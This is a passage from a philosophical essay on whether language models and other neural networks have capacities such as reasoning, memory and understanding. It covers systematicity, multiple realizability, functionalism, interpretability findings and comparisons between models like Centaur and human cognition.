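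Both worries carry over to neural networks, where researchers can deliberately cause learning, loss and revision. If ablating a component wipes out ten related answers, the component might only supply something all ten need, as a nutrient supply would. An interchange intervention can give better evidence. If giving a state the value it has for Harry changes all ten answers from John to Harry, and changes nothing else, it is hard to regard the state as only a supply.

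### Whether the standard is too strict

People don't fully meet the criteria. For example, they are more likely to accept an invalid argument when they already believe its conclusion, so their reasoning is not independent of content. A strict version of the criteria would therefore imply that humans can't reason.

Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply with their distinction between competence and performance. Most people can't make sense of "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn blame limited resources such as memory and attention, and note that people often do better with more time or a pencil and paper. Perhaps our beliefs interfere with our reasoning in a similar way. But by Millière and Rathkopf's test, this excuses errors, in people and machines alike, only if the interference comes from outside the parts that do the reasoning. If content affects the reasoning itself,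 it seems more sensible to loosen the standard than to conclude that nobody reasons. Fodor and Pylyshyn left some room for this, since they predicted only that minds would "pretty generally" treat logically similar inferences alike.

Another problem is that some capacities don't seem to need structure. If you can recognise your grandmother's face but not your neighbour's, you still really recognise your grandmother. Fodor and Pylyshyn make a similar point about vocabulary, noting that someone can know what "cat" refers to without knowing what "deciduous conifer" refers to. They also accept that networks may be the right account of any mental processes that consist of statistical inference, though they doubt there are many.

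So the criteria can't be part of what it is to have a cognitive capacity in general. They are much more plausible for capacities where it matters who is doing what to whom, such as reasoning, language and tracking beliefs. For example, "Anna thinks Ben is lying" and "Ben thinks Anna is lying" contain the same words but describe different beliefs.

### From SCAN to meta-learning

For about thirty years, critics could point out that networks were bad at recombining what they had learned. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni demonstrated this especially clearly in 2018, using a set of about 20,000 commands called SCAN. The networks had to turn each command into a series of actions, so that "walk twice" became WALK WALK. Lake and Baroni first trained recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, on a random 80 percent of the commands. The best networks got more than 99 percent of the rest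 right.

They then made one change to the training data, so that "jump" appeared only as a command on its own while the other verbs appeared in many combinations. A person who knows what "jump" and "walk twice" mean can immediately work out "jump twice". Even the best networks got only about 1 percent of the new "jump" commands right.

In 2023 Lake and Baroni reported that a transformer could use words correctly in new phrases after a different kind of training, which they called meta-learning for compositionality. The network was trained on a long series of tiny languages, and each question came with a few worked examples. Memorising what a word meant didn't help, because its meaning changed from one language to the next. The network had to infer the meaning from the examples and apply it in a new phrase, which is close to a definition of variable binding.

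After this training, the network made errors on fewer than 1 percent of the "jump" commands. Lake and Baroni also compared it with people on an invented language, in which "dax" stood for a red circle and "fep" meant doing something three times. People got about 81 percent of the new phrases exactly right, and the network got about 82 percent. The network made some of the same kinds of mistakes as people, but its training had included typical human errors. It failed completely on SCAN commands that required longer series of actions than it had practised. This is a failure of what Fodor and Pylyshyn call productivity, which they distinguished from systematicity.

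The result removed the simplest reason for thinking that networks lack internal structure, but it did not show that they have any. Of the three criteria, only systematic generalization can be tested from the outside, and the program with separate subtraction routines for pencils and chickens would pass such a test. Fodor and Pylyshyn had not denied that a network could behave systematically, but they held that the only known way for it to do so was to implement a classical system.

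Once a network behaves systematically, more correct answers can't settle whether it implements a classical architecture, just as listening to the Danish boys wouldn't reveal which grammar each had learned. McGrath and Russin consider it an empirical possibility that today's networks succeed because they contain some of the structures that classical theorists described. To find out, researchers have to change one state inside a network and see which answers change together, something Evans could only imagine doing to a speaker.

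## The view that any mechanism filling the role counts

If those experiments found no classical structure in a network that still added and reasoned perfectly well, functionalists would not be troubled. They hold that anything counts as a belief, a pain or an ability to add if it plays the right role, whatever it is made of. Its role is what causes it, what it causes, and how it affects other states of the system.

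This differs from the view that the right performance is enough, because the role includes effects inside the system. Block's lookup machine gives sensible replies, but nothing in it works like a belief that leads to further beliefs.

### Octopuses and money

A turnstile that opens for two coins has two states. In the first, a coin moves it into the second without opening the gate. In the second, a coin opens the gate and returns it to the first. These transitions fully define the two states, so the second could be a lowered lever or a charge on a chip.

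Hilary Putnam, in *The nature of mental states* (1975), a paper that first appeared in 1967, proposed that pain is a state of this kind, though one of a whole organism. He described the organism by a machine table. For every combination of an internal state and a set of sensory inputs, the table gives the probability of each next state and of each movement. Two organisms can therefore share a table without sharing any chemistry. On Putnam's hypothesis, being in pain is having the right kind of table and receiving the right kind of input, for example from sensors that normally signal damage. (He added a condition to stop a swarm of bees from counting as a single creature in pain.)

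The rival theory was that pain is a physical and chemical state of the brain. This requires a single such state that occurs in mammals, reptiles and octopuses whenever they are in pain, and that could not occur in any creature unable to feel pain. Putnam accepted that such a state might exist, since evolution produced very similar eyes in octopuses and mammals by separate routes and might have done the same with pain. But he thought it overwhelmingly probable that at least one psychological state, such as hunger, has a different physical basis in octopuses and mammals, which would be enough to refute a theory meant to cover all psychological states.

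Putnam's evidence was indirect. We judge whether an animal is thirsty by its behaviour, and similar behaviour is better evidence of similar organisation than of similar chemistry. He offered his view as an empirical hypothesis, not as an analysis of what the word "pain" means.

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, made a similar argument about the sciences in general. Gresham's law in economics holds, roughly, that bad money drives out good. It is a law about monetary exchanges, and people have paid with strings of wampum, dollar bills and signed cheques. Every such exchange is a physical event, but a physical description that covered them all would be "wildly disjunctive", a long list joined by "or". It would be an extraordinary accident if physicists had a law about everything on that list and nothing else. Economists can still state a law about money, because what matters to the law is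 what people do with these things. Fodor expected psychology to be related to neurology in much the same way. (Later critics, among them Jaegwon Kim and Lawrence Shapiro, doubted that things so different underneath share enough laws to form one kind.)

Fodor also thought it increasingly likely that automata could fit psychological descriptions without fitting any neurological ones. He added that equivalent automata "can be made out of practically anything".

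This weakens the objection that a language model runs on the wrong material, but it doesn't show that any particular model can reason. Fodor assumed that the automata he was discussing had a psychology effectively identical to some organism's, whereas we are still trying to find out whether a language model resembles us in the relevant way.

### One algorithm in two materials, or two algorithms for one job

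"The same capacity can have different mechanisms" can mean either that the same algorithm can run in different materials or that different algorithms can do the same job. Chandaria and colleagues illustrate both with the task of sorting a list of names. A laptop and a person with index cards can both use bubble sort, which goes through the list repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. The laptop could also use merge sort, which splits the list, sorts the halves and merges them. Both algorithms produce the same sorted list, though merge sort usually needs far fewer comparisons when the list is long.

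Chandaria and colleagues represent Marr's levels with two mappings. One, g, maps each physical system to the algorithm it runs, and the other, h, maps each algorithm to the function it computes. Both are many-to-one, so different systems can run the same algorithm and different algorithms can compute the same function.

If having a capacity means running a certain algorithm, then brains and chips could both have it, but a system that computed the same function by a different algorithm would not. If having it means computing the function in any suitably general way, then all these systems would have it. Octopuses and wampum are evidence that g is many-to-one for psychological kinds, but they fit both views equally well, so they don't show which is right.

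Arguments about language models are usually about the algorithm. Singh's network answers questions about order by comparing positions on a line. Even if silicon is as good as neurons, that doesn't settle whether comparing positions is a way of reasoning.

Putnam's definition is stricter than "any mechanism counts" suggests. A machine table specifies which state follows which, so it is more like an algorithm than a function. Bubble sort and merge sort go through different states, so their tables would differ unless the tables left out everything between the unsorted list and the sorted one. Read strictly, Putnam's hypothesis counts a robot that goes through the same steps we do, but not one that gets the same results in another way.

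Fodor's account of kinds offers a better argument for letting different algorithms count. He held, roughly, that things form a kind if there are laws about them, and laws cover cases that have never come up as well as those that have. If someone can add, you can predict that they will get the same total whichever number comes first and will manage sums they have never seen. These predictions hold for a child who carries digits and for one who uses an abacus. Predictions about which sums take longest, or which mistakes are common, hold for only one of them. So by Fodor's test, the two children share a capacity for some purposes and not for others.

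### How finely to describe the role

How many mechanisms can fill a role depends on how much detail we use to describe the role. Here are three descriptions of adding whole numbers, each at a different level of detail.

| Description of the role | What fills it | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse: turns two quantities into their total | A child, a cash register, a large table of sums, two jugs of water emptied into a third | Anything that gets the total wrong |
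| Middle: takes symbols for two numbers and works out the total by steps that do not depend on having met that pair before | A child, a cash register, someone with an abacus, a network with an unfamiliar but general method | The jugs and the table |
| Fine: adds digits column by column from the right, keeps each carry in mind, and makes more mistakes when there are more carries | People who use the written method they learned at school | The cash register, someone with an abacus, people who add from the left |

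On the coarse description, almost anything can add. On the fine one, not even all competent humans can.

In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block argues that functionalism has the same problems its defenders find in behaviourism and physicalism. The top and bottom rows show how it could. If the role is specified coarsely, the lookup table qualifies, as it does under behaviourism. Specifying the role finely excludes creatures that differ from us in ways that seem irrelevant, which was Putnam's objection to identifying mental states with brain states.

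Putnam saw some of this. He remarked that everything is, under some description, an automaton of the kind he described, and he expected the tables of different species to match only "within wide and ill defined limits". He hoped that psychologists would eventually find laws that hold across species, and that these would show what kind of organisation each psychological state requires.

Until then, we need some other way to choose a level of description. Chandaria and colleagues propose that for consciousness, the right level is the coarsest one that keeps every difference that matters. The rule seems useful for adding too, but what matters depends on why we are asking. If we want to know whether someone will get new sums right, the middle description is probably enough. A teacher who wants to know why a pupil keeps writing 52 for 37 + 25 needs the fine one, which shows that the pupil is forgetting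 to carry. It would at least help to choose the level before testing a model, since anyone who chooses it afterwards can get almost any verdict they like.

Describing brains raises the same problem. In 1999 the philosophers William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued that Putnam had used an unrealistic notion of a brain state. Neuroscientists identify brain areas partly by what the areas do, and different species may well share areas identified this way. If so, an octopus and a mammal that are both in pain might be in the same brain state.

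McGrath and Russin reply that this looks plausible only as long as all the examples are animals. An artificial network could share a brain area with a person only if "brain area" meant whatever does a certain job. Bechtel and Mundale could then keep the claim that mental states are brain states, but only by redefining brain states as the functional states that Putnam originally proposed.

### Learning from an implementation

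People have often used multiple realizability as an excuse for ignoring mechanisms. If a mind could run on neurons or on silicon, the details of either can look like a distraction. McGrath and Russin think this reasoning confuses two kinds of autonomy. Given some plausible assumptions, multiple realizability does support ontological autonomy, which means that psychological kinds are not identical to physical kinds. But it doesn't follow that psychology has methodological autonomy, which would mean that researchers could and should study the mind without studying what it runs on.

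Their example is chess. You can play it with ordinary pieces, with coconuts in the sand or on a computer, so being a pawn doesn't depend on shape or material. If you know the rules, you can ignore what the pawns are made of. But if you had to work out the rules by watching people play, the pieces themselves could help. The pieces in the front row all have the same size and shape, which is a good clue that they all move in the same way. Coconuts might not give you that clue, but it is useful when you have it. Psychologists also have to work out the rules by watching, because nobody has told them what the rules are.

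The same point applies to the "mere implementation" objection, which holds that a neural network is uninformative if it turns out to implement a classical system. McGrath and Russin argue that the objection relies on two senses of "implementation". In the strict sense, the theory specifies every step in advance, and a system that departs from any of them doesn't implement it, just as a game with different rules isn't chess. Few psychological theories are complete enough for this. In the looser sense, a network implements grammatical structure if something in it broadly fits what linguists describe, and linguists can learn from the ways it differs from their theories. Researchers can then investigate which grammatical operations the network uses, and whether it could learn them from data or needed some built-in bias. McGrath and Russin's charge is that Fodor and Pylyshyn used the loose sense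 to count networks as implementations, then the strict sense to conclude that psychologists could ignore them.

This also makes the problem of grain easier to handle, because nobody has to finish describing a role before looking inside a system. Suppose psychologists had listed carrying as part of adding, and then found a network with a fully general method that never carries. They might reasonably decide that carrying belongs to one way of adding and not to adding itself. But if we revise the role every time a mechanism doesn't fit it, any mechanism will fit. McGrath and Russin call today's networks the most plausible examples so far of human capacities in another medium. They don't claim that any particular network has passed this test, and say that showing conclusively that one has will take more technical work.

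### Mechanistic chauvinism

Millière and Rathkopf think that people are often too reluctant to make this kind of revision. They define mechanistic chauvinism as the tendency to treat any substantive difference between a model's strategy and ours as evidence that the model's solution isn't general, even when the model does at least as well as people. If a model has learned a general algorithm for addition that differs somewhat from the one humans use, they hold that the difference alone is no reason to deny that the model can add.

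They require the model's strategy to be robust and to generalize, which rules out a giant table of memorised sums. They accept that research on models must begin with human capacities, since those are the ones we know about. But they want us to treat these as what the philosopher Ali Boyle calls investigative kinds, which tell researchers what to look for at first without setting conditions that every case must meet. Whether a model has a given competence should then be an empirical question. They warn that we can easily lose sight of this if we assume that competences differ partly in how they are physically implemented.

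This seems right as a reply to someone who infers from a model's strangeness that it will fail on new cases. Unfamiliarity is a reason to test the model more widely, and further tests can show whether it does fail. But Millière and Rathkopf also sum up chauvinism in the slogan "all cognitive kinds are *human* cognitive kinds", which is a different claim. Someone could accept that a model's method is completely general and still hold that "reasoning" names a human process, so evidence about generality would not answer them.

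Generality also has to be defined over some range. A table of all one million sums of two numbers from 0 to 999 leaves no new cases in that range to test it on, and a network with a good general method may still fail on numbers that are too long for it. The two could be indistinguishable by their scores on small numbers, so Millière and Rathkopf's condition is partly about what happens inside the system.

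### Three tiers of understanding

This helps us decide when not to dismiss an unfamiliar mechanism, but it doesn't describe what a good one would look like. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) give a much more detailed proposal in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They start from the idea, shared by many philosophers, that understanding something means grasping how its parts or aspects are connected. They then distinguish three tiers of understanding, each with its own kind of mechanism, and argue that researchers have found all three in neural networks.

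The lowest tier is conceptual understanding, which connects the different ways one thing can appear. The phrase "San Francisco's most famous landmark" and a photograph of an orange bridge have little in common on the surface. To connect them, a model needs an internal state that responds to both. Researchers call such a state a feature and usually think of it as a direction in the space of a layer's activity.

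In 2024 Templeton and colleagues reported that Claude 3 Sonnet had a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in different languages, and it was most active only when the input referred to the bridge. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model said it was the bridge.

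This is good evidence of a single state that unifies many appearances, which is what the definition requires. But Beckmann and Queloz cite a stricter condition for a feature to represent something, that the model has to use it in a way that explains its success at a task. Forcing the feature to ten times its maximum shows that it can influence what the model writes, but not that the model relies on it at normal strength to answer questions about the bridge correctly. A more direct test would be to remove the feature, or replace it with the one for another bridge, and see which answers change. Researchers disagree about how reliable the method for finding these features is, since it can pick up statistical artefacts. Evans would also have wanted to know whether the feature combines freely with others before calling it a concept.

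The next kind is state-of-the-world understanding, in which a model connects features to represent facts. Beckmann and Queloz describe an idealised case in which a feed-forward layer has a strong connection from the bridge feature to a feature for being in San Francisco, so that activating the first activates the second. This connection captures more than a likely sequence of words, because it works however the text refers to the bridge. But it also resembles the wiring in Fodor and Pylyshyn's network, where one node simply activated another. The same kind of connection could represent the bridge as being in Los Angeles. Beckmann and Queloz hold that understanding depends on connections that exist in the actual world, so establishing it requires checking the facts as well as inspecting the mechanism.

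Their best example of this tier is the Othello network, which keeps track of facts as they change. Li and colleagues trained it without any games that began with one particular opening move, about a quarter of all possible games, and it still produced legal moves in those games. Simple probes for black and white discs did badly, but Nanda and colleagues later had much more success probing for "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. Both teams also found that when they altered the network's internal board, its moves changed to match.

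So the network represents a changing state of affairs and uses the representation, as the definition requires. But the world it represents has only 64 squares, each with three possible states. The network also seemed to rely less on its internal board near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules work well enough when few squares are left. Beckmann and Queloz found that the directions for neighbouring squares lie close together, much as the squares do on a real board. They say that they didn't test whether the network uses this layout, and that some of it may come from the probing method.

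The highest tier is principled understanding, which connects many facts through a rule that explains them all. Beckmann and Queloz think a model has it when it learns a compact circuit that produces the right output for a whole class of inputs, instead of memorising answers.

Beckmann and Queloz consider a simple circuit called an induction head, which completes repeated patterns. Suppose "Michael Jordan" has appeared in a text and "Michael" now appears again. At the first "Jordan", an attention head in an early layer has recorded that the previous token was "Michael". A head in a later layer finds the token with that record, "Jordan", and copies it. The circuit works equally well on random tokens, so it abstracts over content. But it doesn't connect any facts, and they conclude that it falls short of principled understanding. Their main example of such understanding is the small network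 that learned clock arithmetic, which replaced its memorised answers with a general method.

A circuit like this stays fixed once training ends, so Beckmann and Queloz call the understanding crystallized. They distinguish it from fluid understanding, the ability to discover a new principle while working on a new kind of problem. They thought that the language models of the time were typically worse at this than people, and cited ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. Such judgements go out of date quickly. Claude's part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes it hard to believe that models can only reapply solutions they learned in training, even though the mechanism behind it is unknown.

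The clock-arithmetic network meets the definition of principled understanding, but the definition may be too generous. A pocket calculator also has a compact circuit that gives the right answer for a whole class of inputs, and hardly anyone thinks it understands addition. Beckmann and Queloz could reply that the network discovered its method, whereas engineers designed the calculator's. But a chip with a copy of the network's circuit would work in the same way without having discovered anything. Perhaps grasping a principle also means being able to do other things with it, such as explaining it or recognising a new problem where it applies. Correct answers to new sums, which are the main evidence of grasping in this case, don't show that the network can do either.

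## The view that the mechanism must resemble the human one

One reason to deny that a calculator understands addition is that it doesn't add the way people do. People who think the mechanism must resemble the human one make a similar argument about language models. Most of them require the same algorithm but not the same material, so they can accept that silicon might do what neurons do.

Supporters of this view can defend it by pointing to what we explain when we attribute a capacity, without appealing to loyalty to our own species. When we say that a girl can subtract, we explain her right answers, but also why some problems take her longer, why she makes certain mistakes and what she will find easy to learn next. A machine with a different algorithm might share only the right answers, and anyone who used the same word for both would then keep expecting similarities that weren't there.

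### Same steps, same basic operations

Pylyshyn (1984), in *Constraining Functional Architecture*, explains what likeness would involve. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same output for every input. They are strongly equivalent if they also run the same algorithm on the same functional architecture, meaning the basic operations a system performs without intermediate steps of thought.

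A machine's basic operations matter because they affect how hard each problem is. Suppose a program looks up a name in a table. An ordinary computer can go straight to a stored item, so the number of steps hardly depends on the length of the table. A Turing machine can imitate the program and find the same entry, but it has to move along a tape one cell at a time, and the number of steps grows with the square of the number of items.

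The way a program's resource use grows with its input is therefore a clue to its algorithm, even for someone who can't look inside. Pylyshyn calls two programs complexity-equivalent if their use of time, memory and other resources varies with the input in the same way. Absolute times don't count, since one machine may be faster than the other. He considers complexity-equivalence necessary for strong equivalence but not sufficient. In *What is Cognitive Science?*, he gives the example of a calculator that takes longer to find the logarithms of large numbers than of small ones, adds large and small numbers equally fast, and is especially quick with the logarithm of 1. To explain these differences, you have to describe the calculator's method, and perhaps whether the logarithm of 1 was stored in advance.

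Psychologists use people's reaction times and errors in the same way. Researchers have explained many of children's subtraction mistakes, which can look random, by working out the detailed, slightly wrong rules the children were following. But reaction times can mislead. Someone who imagines scanning a picture may take longer over greater distances only because they know that real scanning would. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* raises the deeper objection that timing and similar evidence can't favour one algorithm over another unless each computational state corresponds to a type of brain state. If so, anyone who wants to show that a system uses the same kind of algorithm as humans has to study the brain as well.

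A language model has no obvious counterpart to a reaction time, because every token passes through the same number of layers however hard the problem is. People generally take longer over a choice when they are more uncertain, so Centaur's developers substituted a measure of how evenly Centaur spread its probabilities over the options. This measure accounted for much of the variation in people's reaction times, with an R² of 0.87, against 0.75 for the model Centaur was built from. Da Pelo and colleagues reply that the measure comes entirely from probabilities that training had already fitted to human choices, so it gives no separate information about processing. Pylyshyn had made the general point decades earlier that a program doesn't explain a reaction time by calculating it and printing it next to the answer, however accurate it is, because the time has to reflect how the program gets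 the answer.

### Water, memory and jade

Another argument for likeness starts from how words get their meaning. People talked about water for thousands of years without knowing that it was H₂O. In the 1970s Saul Kripke and Putnam argued that the word referred to H₂O all along, because people used it for whatever was in their lakes and rivers. A liquid that looked and tasted the same but had a different chemical make-up would not be water. (This is the same Putnam who argued that people and octopuses could share mental states.)

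Perhaps "memory", like "water", refers to whatever underlies the cases people first applied the word to, even though they didn't know what that was. People first applied "memory" to something they found in themselves and each other. If the word refers to the process behind those cases, a system that stores and retrieves information by a different process doesn't have memory. In 2004 the philosopher Robert Rupert made a similar argument about notebooks. People remember a pair of words better if they made up the link between them themselves, whereas a notebook keeps all its entries equally well. Rupert concluded that notebooks and human memories belong to different scientific kinds.

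But a sundial and a quartz watch are both clocks, because "clock" refers to anything that does a certain job. It isn't obvious that "memory" is more like "water" than like "clock". Pylyshyn himself assumes that cognitive phenomena form a natural kind, but he thinks research could overturn this assumption.

In *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, Kim (1992) gives a reason to care about mechanisms that doesn't depend on the meaning of words. He grants that pain might have one physical basis in humans, another in reptiles and a third in Martians. Within each group, a strict law could connect pain with its physical basis. He worries about laws meant to cover all three groups.

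He compares pain to jade, which turned out to be two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose you examine a thousand pieces of jade and all are green. You would expect the next piece to be green too. Then you learn that all thousand were jadeite. You have excellent evidence about jadeite but none about nephrite, so you can't conclude that jade in general is green. Philosophers call a kind projectible if what you learn from some members gives you reason to expect the same of others, which is true of jadeite but not of jade.

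If pain is like jade, experiments on humans give us no grounds for predictions about Martians. Kim concluded that multiply realized psychological kinds would be "disqualified as proper scientific kinds". McClamrock quotes this phrase in *Emergence Unscathed* and disputes the conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* describes Kim as reversing the usual argument. Fodor had used multiple realizability to defend psychology as an independent science, but Kim used it to question whether psychology was a single science.

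The same problem arises when people give a model a test designed for humans. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, cite OpenAI's report that GPT-4 beat about 88 percent of test takers on the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Law schools use the LSAT because people who do well on it tend to do well in their courses. But all the evidence for that comes from humans, just as all the jade was jadeite, so we can't infer from GPT-4's percentile how well it would do in law school. Even very safe expectations about people can fail for a model. For example, GPT-4 could count thirty letters but usually not twenty-nine.

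Some inferences can still hold when the mechanisms differ. Jadeite and nephrite are both called jade largely because both are tough enough to carve into fine ornaments. If a stone is jade, you can expect to be able to carve it, whichever mineral it is. Similarly, it is fairly safe to expect a model to have the skills that its developers trained and tested it for, and much less safe to expect whatever else usually comes with those skills in people. Researchers can also find out which abilities tend to occur together in models by testing many of them, as psychologists did with people.

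### Shapiro's corkscrews

Kim didn't dispute that multiple realization happens. More recently, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* notes, some critics have questioned even that.

In 2000 the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro used corkscrews as an example. If two corkscrews differ only in that one is steel and the other aluminium, it seems wrong to say that they work by different mechanisms, because both metals are rigid enough and the difference doesn't affect how they remove corks. A waiter's corkscrew, which has a single lever that rests on the rim of the bottle, does work differently from the type with two wings and a set of gears. But it is hard to find any general truths about both types except that they remove corks, which is just what "corkscrew" means.

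This creates a dilemma for anyone who says that brains and language models reason by different mechanisms. If the differences don't affect how they reason, the mechanisms are alike in every way that matters, which satisfies people who require likeness. If the differences do affect how they reason, there may be nothing interesting to discover about reasoners in general.

That last step seems too quick. Any method of sorting a long list of n items by comparing two at a time provably needs at least roughly n log₂ n comparisons in the worst case. This holds for laptops and for people with index cards, and nobody could learn it from the meaning of "sort". So a task can have laws that apply to everything that performs it, though there may not be many for a capacity as loosely defined as reasoning.

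Shapiro and Thomas Polger later set out conditions for a true case of multiple realization, in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016). Applied to psychology, they come to roughly this:

- Psychologists have good reason to put the two systems in the same kind.
- Scientists who study mechanisms have good reason to put them in different kinds.
- The differences in mechanism are differences in the very features that make both systems members of the psychological kind. (Steel and aluminium corkscrews fail the equivalent of this.)
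- These differences go beyond the variation that psychologists already find within the kind.

### Centaur and the two rockets

Centaur is a useful test case for these conditions because Da Pelo and colleagues compare it in detail with a theory of what people do. They use a game called the two-step task, in which a player first picks one of two rockets. Each rocket flies to its usual planet 70 percent of the time and to the other planet 30 percent of the time. The player then picks one of two aliens on that planet, each with a slowly changing chance of handing over treasure.

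Suppose your rocket goes to a planet it rarely visits, and you find treasure there. You could take the same rocket again because it led to treasure, which psychologists call a model-free strategy. Or you could switch to the rocket that usually flies to that planet, which is a model-based strategy because it uses a model of where each rocket tends to go.

On the standard theory, people mix the two strategies. In the model-free part, they keep an estimate Q of each option's value and update it after every result to Q + αδ, where δ is how much better or worse the result was than expected and α is how fast they learn. In the model-based part, they work out each rocket's value by multiplying each planet's value by the chance of landing there and adding the results. If the planets are worth 0.8 and 0.2, the rocket that flies to the better one 70% of the time is worth 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62,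 and the other rocket, which flies there 30% of the time, is worth 0.38.

Centaur's weights stay fixed throughout the game. It receives the whole history of the session as text, and its attention heads retrieve information from that text. This looks like a different mechanism from the human one, and the difference concerns how past results affect the next choice, which is what makes something a case of learning from reward. The difference also seems to go beyond the differences among people, who vary in how much they rely on each strategy. So Centaur plausibly meets every condition except perhaps the requirement that psychologists have good reason to class it with people. Its choices closely resemble people's, but this is weak evidence because its developers trained it to produce that resemblance. We can use the Polger–Shapiro conditions to judge whether two cases of a capacity count as different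 realizations of it, but not whether something is a case of the capacity.

The difference in mechanism is also less certain than it looks, because Da Pelo and colleagues infer it from Centaur's general design. A network with fixed weights could still compute running estimates of value in its residual stream as it reads the history, and they did not check whether Centaur does.

Their framework, LAPITHS, includes a scoring system called the Minimal Cognitive Grid, which rates a system's structure, its generality and how well its performance matches that of humans. For structure, they check whether Centaur updates its parameters after each result, evaluates rockets in the model-based way, retains information between a choice and its outcome, and has a human memory limit of three or four items. They find that Centaur meets only the third of these criteria, and give it 0.17 out of 1 for structure.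 It gets 0.37 for generality, because it can't see or move, and 0.96 for matching human performance. Structure counts for half of the total score, which is 0.42. Changing the weights by up to 30 percent leaves the total between 0.32 and 0.51.

On the Grid, only a system that matches the human average gets full marks for accuracy, so a system that is more accurate than people loses marks. A system also loses marks if it can hold more in mind than people can. This scoring is sensible for choosing a model with which to study human memory, but it would be an odd way to find out whether something can remember.

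One of their experiments is weaker than it appears. The general-purpose models that came close to Centaur's fit had access to information about which aliens would give a reward in the current round. Without that information, the prediction errors of the two models they report rose to 0.669 and 0.688, compared with 0.693 for chance. But their claim that a good fit doesn't reveal the mechanism doesn't depend on this result.

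Da Pelo and colleagues also show how easy it can be to produce patterns that resemble brain activity. They gave language models one example of activity levels in fourteen brain regions and asked them to generate such levels for each choice. Gemini 2.5 Pro's patterns correlated on average at 0.93 with those from people's brain scans, although the sizes of the numbers were far off. The researchers note that the models may largely have been reproducing the example.

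### Resnik's aliens

Linguists are having a related argument. *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) proposes that language models can serve as model systems for human language, much as mice do for human diseases. *Are Language Models Models?* (Resnik, 2026) objects at each of Marr's levels: the physical systems are obviously different, there is little reason to expect the algorithms to match, and even a good computational account would still have to be connected to what the brain's many specialised parts do in real time. *Across the Levels of Analysis* (Nair and Phillips, 2026) also appeals to Marr, and argues that explaining how people predict upcoming language takes more than a model's probabilities.

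Futrell and Mahowald expect the algorithms to be somewhat alike because systems that solve the same hard problem tend to arrive at similar solutions. Resnik answers that sharks and dolphins both have to find prey, but sharks sense electricity and dolphins listen for echoes. He also imagines two aliens who read nearly everything ever written and become brilliant conversationalists within a year, and he sees no reason to expect their heads to work like ours. Medical researchers study influenza in ferrets because they already know that ferrets' lungs resemble ours in the relevant ways, not because a ferret with flu looks like a person with flu.

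Futrell and Mahowald (2026) reply in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* that dolphin scientists would learn a great deal if they could examine some sharks, because they would have to ask what finding prey really requires. They also disagree with Resnik, who divides human language into very distinct problems, which makes a shared solution less likely. They think people handle sounds, grammar and meaning in a much more unified way. They warn against demanding a neat circuit that exactly carries out some linguistic function, since nobody will find one in a brain either.

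Resnik seems right that impressive conversation is poor evidence of a human mechanism, but his examples don't support the view that a capacity requires one. His aliens really can converse, and sharks can find prey. Kodner and colleagues compare learning about human language from language models to learning how birds fly from aeroplanes. But aeroplanes do fly, so someone who insists on likeness would have to argue that "reasoning", unlike "flying", names a particular way of getting a result.

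### People and animals that do it differently

If reasoning is a particular way of getting results, it isn't clear which person's way counts. In the two-step task, some people rely almost entirely on the model-free strategy, others almost entirely on the model-based one, and many fall in between. The same person also relies less on the model-based strategy when given something else to remember. Nobody concludes from these differences that only some people can learn from rewards.

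Pylyshyn distinguishes algorithms from basic operations. On his account, what people believe and want can change their strategy but must not directly change their basic operations. People who play the game differently could therefore still share an architecture, which a model would also have to share. However, he allows that practice, illness and growing up can alter the architecture. Kim likewise accepts that the physical basis of pain might vary within a species, or even change over one organism's life. If such variation is common, the problem with jade arises among people as well, and psychologists have to check whether a finding about one group holds for another.

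Animals are an even harder case for a strict version of the view. Pigeons pass tests of transitive inference, and hardly anyone would say that they have a memory only if it works exactly like ours. Da Pelo and colleagues don't insist on a human mechanism either, and propose a "minimal cognitive core" that apes could share with us. A system with this core combines information from its senses, moves between internal states in ways that work like inferences and respond to feedback, and chooses actions that affect what it perceives next. Centaur would not qualify, because it only reads and writes text. Running exactly the algorithm that people use in the two-step task would not change that, because the core is about how perception, inference and action connect.

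## The view that a capacity must be integrated with the rest of the system

On the integration view, a system has a capacity only if many of the system's other processes can use the results. For example, a language model might have a circuit that puts events in order perfectly, by the same steps people use, but whose result affects only the choice between the words "before" and "after". The model couldn't use the result to plan a journey, explain an answer or notice that two of its own statements conflict. On this view, only the circuit can put events in order, not the model as a whole.

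Da Pelo and colleagues' minimal core was also about how the parts of a system connect. But integration here doesn't require senses or a body, so a program that only reads and writes text could have it.

### Stich on beliefs

The view owes a lot to a distinction the philosopher Stephen Stich drew in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978). When you understand a sentence, your brain relies on stored information about grammar. Stich argued that the states storing this information aren't beliefs, and he called them subdoxastic, meaning "below belief". People can usually say what they believe, but they can't say which rules of grammar their brains are using. Subdoxastic states also don't combine freely with a person's beliefs, the way beliefs do with one another.

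Suppose a linguist believes that if a certain rule is part of English grammar, then Chomsky is wrong. If she also believes that it is, she will conclude that Chomsky is wrong. But if the rule is only stored in whatever part of her brain processes language, she won't draw that conclusion, even if she relies on the rule in every sentence she speaks.

Evans made a similar point in 1981. A rat that fell ill after eating a food will avoid it, but a man who believes that the food is poisonous can use his belief in many other ways, including to poison somebody else.

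A capacity isn't a belief, but Stich's distinction suggests some tests for the result of any process in a network. We can check whether the result combines with other information to support new inferences, whether the system can report it when asked, and whether it affects plans, so that the system acts now in a way that suits a later step. We can also check whether correcting the result changes all the answers that depend on it. A result can pass some of these tests and fail others, and the view doesn't specify how many uses a result must have before the system counts as having the capacity.

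### Perception and grammar

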